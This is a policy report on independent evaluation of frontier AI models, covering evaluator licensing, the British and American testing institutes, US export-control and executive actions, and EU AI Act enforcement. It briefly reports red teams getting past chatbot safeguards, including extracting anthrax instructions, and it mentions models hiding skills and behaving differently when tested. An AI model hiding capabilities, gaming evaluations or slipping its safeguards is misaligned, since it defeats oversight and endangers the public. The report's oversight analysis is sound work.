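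The university team is the easiest applicant for a cautious official to reject, but it may be the one the field most needs. It can't show experience until someone hires it, and a developer facing a legal deadline is unlikely to hire a beginner. Kalkar and colleagues suggest licences for defined categories of work, so the team could start with, for example, tests of a model's hacking skills. It could also join a consortium led by a more experienced organisation. Kalkar and colleagues would accept detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small applicant instead of a compliance department. The security standard, however, should depend on what the team will see, regardless of its size, because a small team that holds a developer's secrets is as attractive to a thief as a large one.

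### Licensing the weak and shutting out the good

An authority can license evaluators who will miss dangers, or exclude evaluators who would have found them. An evaluator who misses dangers does more harm with a licence than in an open market, because people trust a licence holder more. The credit rating agencies that failed investors before 2008, for example, held a government designation.

The second mistake is harder to detect because nobody knows what an excluded team would have found. It also protects established evaluators from competition. Because so few evaluators are experienced, requiring five years of frontier work for a licence would limit evaluation to a handful of organisations.

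A better test can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas changing the pass mark reduces one but increases the other. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, in which examiners work on cases whose answers the organisers already know. For AI, an authority could train an open-weight model to hide a skill, add examples of cheating to a set of transcripts, or put a false assumption in a mock risk report. The mock report would test the skill METR used when it questioned Anthropic's first answer about training pressure.

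Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the length of the test matters. Suppose a test contains *n* planted faults, an applicant finds each with probability *p*, and the pass mark is *m*. If finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of passing is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults from *n*. Let a good evaluator find 90% of faults on average and a weak one 60%.

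| Test | Good evaluators who fail | Weak evaluators who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faults, pass mark 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 faults, pass mark 9 | 26% | 5% |
| 20 faults, pass mark 16 | 4% | 5% |

If 10 good and 30 weak organisations applied, about nine good ones and five weak ones would pass the first test, so roughly a third of licence holders would be weak. Raising the pass mark to nine would exclude most of the weak ones but also about a quarter of the good ones. If the number of faults were doubled instead, nearly all the good ones would pass and only one or two of the weak ones. The extra faults have to be of different kinds, though, because an evaluator that misses one hidden backdoor will probably miss the next one too.

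Applicants may also work harder on a test than on an ordinary job, which is the human version of evaluation awareness in AI models. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding some test cases among an evaluator's routine work, where feasible.

A proficiency test can show that someone can apply a method, but not that the method works. METR applied its own method competently to GPT-5.6 Sol and got an answer it did not trust. If every licensed evaluator learned the same flawed method, they would all pass the test and make the same errors. Forensic science has separate reviews of whether good evidence supports its methods, and AI evaluation will need the same. Until a method has passed such a review, an authority should license people to use it only if they disclose its limits, and should let teams try other methods.

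### Keeping and losing a licence

The authority has to keep checking evaluators when nobody can be sure at the outset which ones are good. Kalkar and colleagues propose that it review a random sample of each evaluator's work, plus the evaluations with the most at stake and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator with minor faults would get a deadline to fix them. One with unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the authority reconsidered its licence. The authority should not carry out evaluations itself, since it would then be supervising its own competitors.

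SB 813 requires California's agency to consider six grounds for suspending or ending an evaluator's designation: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the evaluator's integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. California should add obsolete methods, a ground in Ohio's bill, because an honest and careful evaluator with good documentation can still be using a test that every new model passes.

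An agency should be sparing in suspending evaluators over cybersecurity incidents. If it suspended them for every incident, it could lose experienced evaluators over minor breaches and would encourage the rest to conceal theirs. It should consider what the attackers could reach, how quickly the evaluator responded and whether it reported the incident promptly, since concealing a breach is a much better reason for suspension than the breach itself.

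An authority can credibly threaten to revoke a licence only if someone else can do the work. If Connecticut fills all five places and then removes one evaluator, it loses a fifth of its capacity and perhaps the only team that understood a particular risk, so officials will be tempted to overlook bad work. Provisional licences for new teams would provide replacements and also make it easier to be strict with established evaluators.

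The rules should also cover a discredited evaluator's past findings. Cancelling them all could leave several developers without a valid audit through no fault of their own, while keeping them would leave the public relying on work the authority no longer trusts. The authority could mark each finding as under review, have another evaluator repeat the evaluations behind the most important ones, and set a date for the rest to expire.

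## Government institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each built a testing body inside government without waiting for licensed evaluators. Both bodies examine unreleased models, although no law requires companies to provide them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

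### Why companies let them in

A realistic test of a weapons risk depends on knowing how attackers would operate, and much of that knowledge is secret. Developers can hire biologists and hackers but don't have an intelligence agency's access to it. UK AISI regards the ability to use such information as the particular advantage of a state evaluator.

Companies also benefit from having the institute's skilled staff attack their products. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a red team at the institute that broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problems and report back. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons.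 OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

A government's finding is also more credible than a company's own. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at hacking. A British government body then tested the model and published the scores, which made it harder for sceptics to dismiss Anthropic's decision as marketing. Cooperation presumably also helps companies argue that a law is unnecessary.

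In return, the institutes accept the company's timetable and confidentiality terms, as well as a lack of authority. CEPA notes that the British institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. If the institute finds a serious flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, the institute can only warn people.

### What Britain's institute has to work with

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for research grants, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The UK government has also promised it dedicated computing.

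In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP does not say what period the money covers, so adding it to the annual figure could be misleading.

CEPA lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that give the institute access to models before deployment. Meta and xAI are not on the list. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and the ability to attract top talent. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests, which helped to build trust but also exposes the institute to the shared blind spots that worry Kalkar and colleagues.

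### How it came to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The institute was then the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The European Union got access later.

The institute was an obvious choice. It had an agreement with Anthropic and had already tested several of the company's models. It had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, so it had hard tests ready and earlier scores for comparison. It also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Bradley told CEPA that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" because of Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. An institute set up in the week of the announcement would have had no such agreement, tests or partnerships.

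The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. It probably had the model before 7 April, because even its light, automated tests used to take one to two weeks, including the report.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

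The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing part, so the test revealed little about its skill with the equipment. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. CEPA's summary, that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, goes well beyond the institute's conclusion.

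In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least that much nearly one time in five.

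Repeated testing has let the institute estimate a trend as well as individual scores. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised that to every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate would mean almost threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

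### What the public gets and what only the company gets

The institute publishes capability scores for named models, the limits of its tests, warnings about testing methods, much of its research and its Inspect software. In a July briefing, for example, it warned that cheap tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

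The institute gives the developer the working details of a successful attack. The public usually hears something more general, such as that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The New York Times watched the institute's staff extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and agreed not to name the system.

Institutes are clearly right to withhold the details of an attack, but it is harder to justify withholding the product's name once the developer has had time to fix the flaw, because customers might want to know which product failed and whether the fix worked. The public account of the GPT-5 case is a better model because it included the product's name, the rough number of flaws and the outcome without helping anyone repeat the attacks.

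### CAISI's agreements and its budget

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it renegotiated them to fit the administration's AI Action Plan before announcing new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

The agreements cover testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which many private evaluators struggle to get. CAISI can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

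This is very good access for an organisation with so little money. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the British institute's annual budget is about $88 million. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

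Until such a bill passes, CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Its leadership has also been unstable. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Concern about a director's links to a developer can be reasonable, but Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the post, and the timing made the decision look political.

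CAISI reports publicly on Chinese models. In May it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can test it without its developer's consent. Less is public about tests of American developers' unreleased models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Most public information about CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, comes from OpenAI.

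### The June order: up to 30 days

Mythos also changed American policy. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to show the government their most capable models early. The text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and it works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skills.
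2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass a threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose together which trusted partners get it next, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

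The 30-day maximum was a compromise. An early draft allowed 90 days and the companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 treats as a common need, but a developer can offer less time or none.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test the model under its separate agreements. CAISI has a small part in the new arrangement. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and NIST, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies they consult.

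The administration finalised the framework on 3 August but did not publish it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the administration also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework. The document was still unpublished in mid-October.

The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, which let companies work out their obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The government could likewise publish the kinds of automated hacking ability that would trigger a review.

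### The export-control episode

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply.

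Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic received the directive in a letter that contained no specific details of the national security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some hacking tasks, and it considered the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

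A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The National Law Review notes that neither letter appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules. No public evaluation accompanied the letters. The government may have had strong evidence, but outsiders could not check whether the flaw was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown or whether the new safeguards fixed it.

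On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### Is it licensing?

The order expressly denies that it authorises any mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing resulted. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and in at least one case decided when the public could have it. In his account, the shutdown of Anthropic's models showed other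 developers what might happen if they refused, so a request to OpenAI two weeks later was hard to treat as optional. The Center is left-leaning, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, also describes the programme as involuntary licensing in practice.

The best legal objection is that the president can't create a licensing system by order. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That is a good reason to doubt that the framework could be enforced on its own, but the Commerce Department relied on existing export law instead. A company has to obey a directive issued under that law while it decides whether to sue.

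Conner's description fits what happened in June and July, but two cases do not show that every later model has needed approval, and the secrecy makes this impossible to check. In some ways companies are worse off than under a licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Conner concedes that action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. This seems the right solution. A government that finds a severe danger should be able to stop a release, but it could also use that power to punish a company that has quarrelled with the president. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over designating the company a "supply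 chain risk".

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and should keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
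2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure resembles how large companies manage financial risk. Its fourth layer is useful because it gives auditors someone senior to report to besides the managers whose work they check.

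But the two-page accord leaves the most important questions about auditors open. It sets no standard for their independence or competence, doesn't settle what they can see, and sets no minimum depth or frequency for audits. It doesn't require the company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. The audit that Illinois will require from 2028 will at least produce a public summary.

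The accord creates no legal duties either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. They note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

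The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
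| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The order of these dates is a problem. The auditors are due to be in place a month before the companies need to have any minimum standards to audit against. The board committees could meet before an auditor has found anything, since Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is also weaker than the others. In the wording Reuters quotes, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

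A company could probably meet the December deadline with a contract it already has. Anthropic might name METR, and OpenAI might name one of its four assessors, although most of those projects cover particular models or tests rather than the company's controls as a whole. The contracts will be more informative than the announcements, and if they give assessors access to incident records and the right to publish, the accord will have achieved something without a law.

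### Comparing the British and American models

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with four companies; early access to Mythos Preview but not to Mythos 5.1 | Agreements with five companies; versions without safeguards; up to 30 days under the June framework |
| Continuity | Growing budget and a record of tests since 2023, but foreign companies control access | Developers are under American jurisdiction, but CAISI has a flat budget and no permanent legal standing |
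| Independence from politics | Part of a ministry, with no power over releases | White House involved in the framework; CAISI director removed after four days |
| Independence from companies | Depends on their goodwill; some leaders came from them | CAISI depends on agreements, but the government can apply pressure |
| Public reporting | Named models, scores and limits | Little on unreleased American models; framework secret |

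The United States has the stronger access, mainly because the leading developers are American. Britain's access looks less secure than its budget. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, after Anthropic paused some outside testing. The June order adds another risk because it envisages a period when only the US government sees a covered model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this as an exclusive preview ahead of any other trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Read literally, the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have cut off British government testers too.

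Neither institute is well protected from politics. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But the institute can't approve or block a release, so a minister has less to gain by interfering with its findings. The risk of political interference is greater in the United States, because the same administration tests models, keeps the criteria secret and has shown that it can switch a product off.

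Britain needs to watch its financial ties to the companies. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the country's new national biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits are for a separate programme, but a government that relies on two developers for its biosecurity work may be more reluctant to publish an embarrassing evaluation of either.

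Britain is well ahead of the United States on public reporting. Its Mythos evaluation showed banks and hospitals what the model had done, how hard the tests were and where the tests fell short. No outsider knows as much about the American benchmark. Britain's institute could go further by listing, for every major release, whether it had access to the model, which version it had and for how long. The list would reveal no trade secrets, and a company that stopped sharing its models would have to explain why.

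## What the European Union can do now

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union can legally demand access to a powerful model and fine a developer that refuses. But it is short of staff and tests. Britain's institute published its Mythos results in April 2026, while the EU's cybersecurity agency did not start testing a version of the model until about September.

### The powers in the AI Act

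The AI Act's toughest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Five articles matter most for evaluation:

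| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 55 | The developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand the access this needs, including source code |
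| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access |

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to run evaluations, as the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice for outside contractors confirms. The Commission can choose both what to test and who tests it. Article 55 binds developers, who choose the tests themselves, and the Commission reads the results. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two articles. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, for example, says Article 55 lets regulators examine models.

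The 3% limit on fines is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million, so the Commission could fine a company with turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

The Commission can't use some of these powers without good evaluations. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office therefore needs to be able to carry out or commission evaluations convincing enough to meet that standard.

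The Act requires a developer to assess its model before putting it on the EU market, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's approval. The Act covers only models on that market, so it may not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use or offers only to American customers. "Model 2", the internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, might therefore fall outside the rules.

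### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The rule that outsiders must do some of the testing comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55. Developers can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which requires developers to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as their own. Developers must also send the AI Office any external reports they have, along with their own report on the model.

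The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it has to treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

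The exception for failed searches is the more worrying of the two, because few evaluators are qualified. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, about the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases, so a developer that starts late could easily run out of time. The exception would be harder to invoke if more evaluators in Europe were qualified, and the AI Office's scoring proposal should help settle who qualifies.

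The Code's terms for evaluators are generous on paper:

- **Access:** where appropriate, evaluators get the model's reasoning text, activations and gradients, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** they get the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time:** the Code gives 20 business days as an example of what is adequate for most risks and methods.
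- **Resources:** they get enough computing to repeat long runs, and engineering support.
- **Confidentiality of tests:** the developer can't store or analyse their queries and the model's answers without permission, which is the guarantee UK AISI has asked for.

Recent evaluations have fallen well short of the Code's example of 20 days. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had even less with OpenAI's Astra. Neither case is necessarily a breach, since 20 days is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer. But Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code, so the AI Office could use Article 91 to ask each company why it considered the time adequate. Asking would take very little effort and would show other developers how seriously the Office takes the rule. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and a developer that hasn't signed has to show by other means that it meets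 Article 55.

The Code also leaves developers a lot of discretion over how they justify their choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This is the cautious choice, but another developer might count refusals as failures and publish a lower score that looks comparable. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and to have them explain each one. The list would make developers much easier to compare, though it wouldn't show which choice was right.

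### Who would do the work

The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, and WSOC-TV reports that it was adding 38 people, who may be largely the same group. Either figure is far below the more than 100 technical staff at Britain's institute, even though the Office also has to enforce rules on copyright policies and summaries of training data. The Office does have some practical experience. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that it was one of three members of an international network that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents in July 2025.

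A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the Office's lead scientific adviser. The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which is one ground for an evaluation under Article 92, but it can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

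Contractors will therefore do much of the testing. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk, such as weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

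Capgemini leads the cyber work with Wavestone, also a consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* says they will model risks, build evaluation tools, design ways to check compliance and carry out assessments on demand. ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before deployment. That would require a change in the law, because a contract for technical help can't impose duties on developers. The Office should also find out what other business the two consultancies do with the companies whose models they will test.

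The average lot is worth €1.5 million. Human baselines for a hundred 16-hour tasks would cost over $1.1 million, more than half of that, before anyone tested a model. The contracts can pay for good threat models and a modest set of tests, but probably not for repeated, thorough testing of every major release.

Other public bodies can help. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has researchers and a testing platform, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has specialists in attacks and defences. The Commission also funds research into better evaluation methods under a topic called *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. Public supercomputers are available for work on open-weight models.

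France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, LNE and the computer science institute Inria, and isn't a separate legal entity. A government can set up a network like this quickly, but the network depends on the resources its members can spare. Because LNE belongs to both INESIA and the Capgemini consortium, some French expertise already reaches the AI Office.

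Most member states have less to offer. Sixteen missed the August 2025 deadline for naming a national authority to enforce the AI Act, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). In November 2026, six of them had still not chosen an authority, and ten had made only provisional decisions. The AI Office can still act because it supervises frontier models itself, but a country that hasn't named an authority is unlikely to have evaluators to lend.

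### Five months to reach Mythos

OpenAI approached the EU first. In May 2026 George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer access to OpenAI's new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May but hadn't decided which body should receive it. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) names ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as the candidates.

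Talks with Anthropic were slower. The Commission had held four or five meetings about Mythos without getting access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission urging that ENISA be given access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

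After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations were testing Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on security. One question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The EU had good reason to settle this first, since ENISA might give the model details of unrepaired flaws in European infrastructure.

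In June, an American export directive barred foreign users from using Mythos 5. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it said it would seek access to models if necessary.

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had access to GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra arrived within about a week of its release on 3 September, whereas Mythos took five months from Anthropic's first announcement.

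ENISA can use Mythos only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders don't know whether the model's safeguards were on.

The arrangement looks voluntary. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, and The Next Web also describes it as voluntary. There is no public sign of a formal demand under Article 92, which would have had to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The new powers may still have helped, since Anthropic knew that the Commission could soon make such a demand. But they can't explain OpenAI's offer, which came almost three months before they took effect. The case is therefore little evidence of how a contested request would go.

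It also left the model with an agency that can't enforce the AI Act against its developer. If ENISA found a serious danger, the AI Office would have to act on it, but permission to use a model for defence may not cover gathering evidence against the company that supplied it. The Office should ask for its own access, explicitly to evaluate systemic risk.

### The July action plan

Most leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU, according to the Commission's action plan of 7 July. In the plan, the Commission promises a call to set up a European evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and could cover other risks, such as biological ones. The Commission expects it to operate in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

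The Commission does not appear to have published the call, its budget or the rules on who may apply. The Portuguese newspaper ECO asked for details in July and had not received an answer when it published *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026). The €200 million mentioned in the plan is for developing AI cybersecurity technology, not for evaluation.

The 2027 target looks ambitious. Capgemini's selection was reported about 18 months after the Commission opened the earlier tender, though the contract may have been signed earlier. If a new call opened in January 2027 and took as long, the winner would be reported around July 2028.

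The eligibility rules will involve a trade-off between using foreign specialists and building expertise in Europe. Much of the world's evaluation experience is in American and British organisations, and the Commission has already chosen an American non-profit to lead its work on weapons risks. If the call excludes such groups, the new body may take years to become good. If it lets them do most of the work from abroad, Europe won't gain the local expertise that the plan calls urgent. A sensible compromise would let foreign specialists join a consortium, as long as the permanent staff, tests and secure computers were in the EU.

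The call also needs to specify who the client is. According to the plan, the new body would help developers comply with the Code and also inform the AI Office's regulatory work. A developer that pays for an evaluation will expect some influence over it, while one that sees the evaluators as part of the regulator may share as little as possible. Public funding and a fixed duty to send the full report to the AI Office would make the body's role clearer. The body won't certify models, so developers shouldn't be able to present the body's report as official approval.

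ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are due to have the plan's testing platform ready by the end of 2026, so that hospitals, banks or power companies can try AI on simulated networks before they use it on real ones. A bank could use it to find out whether a model repairs software flaws reliably, for example. The platform doesn't provide access to models, so participants must bring their own. They also pay their own costs and choose their own methods. The Commission says the platform isn't for checking compliance with the AI Act.

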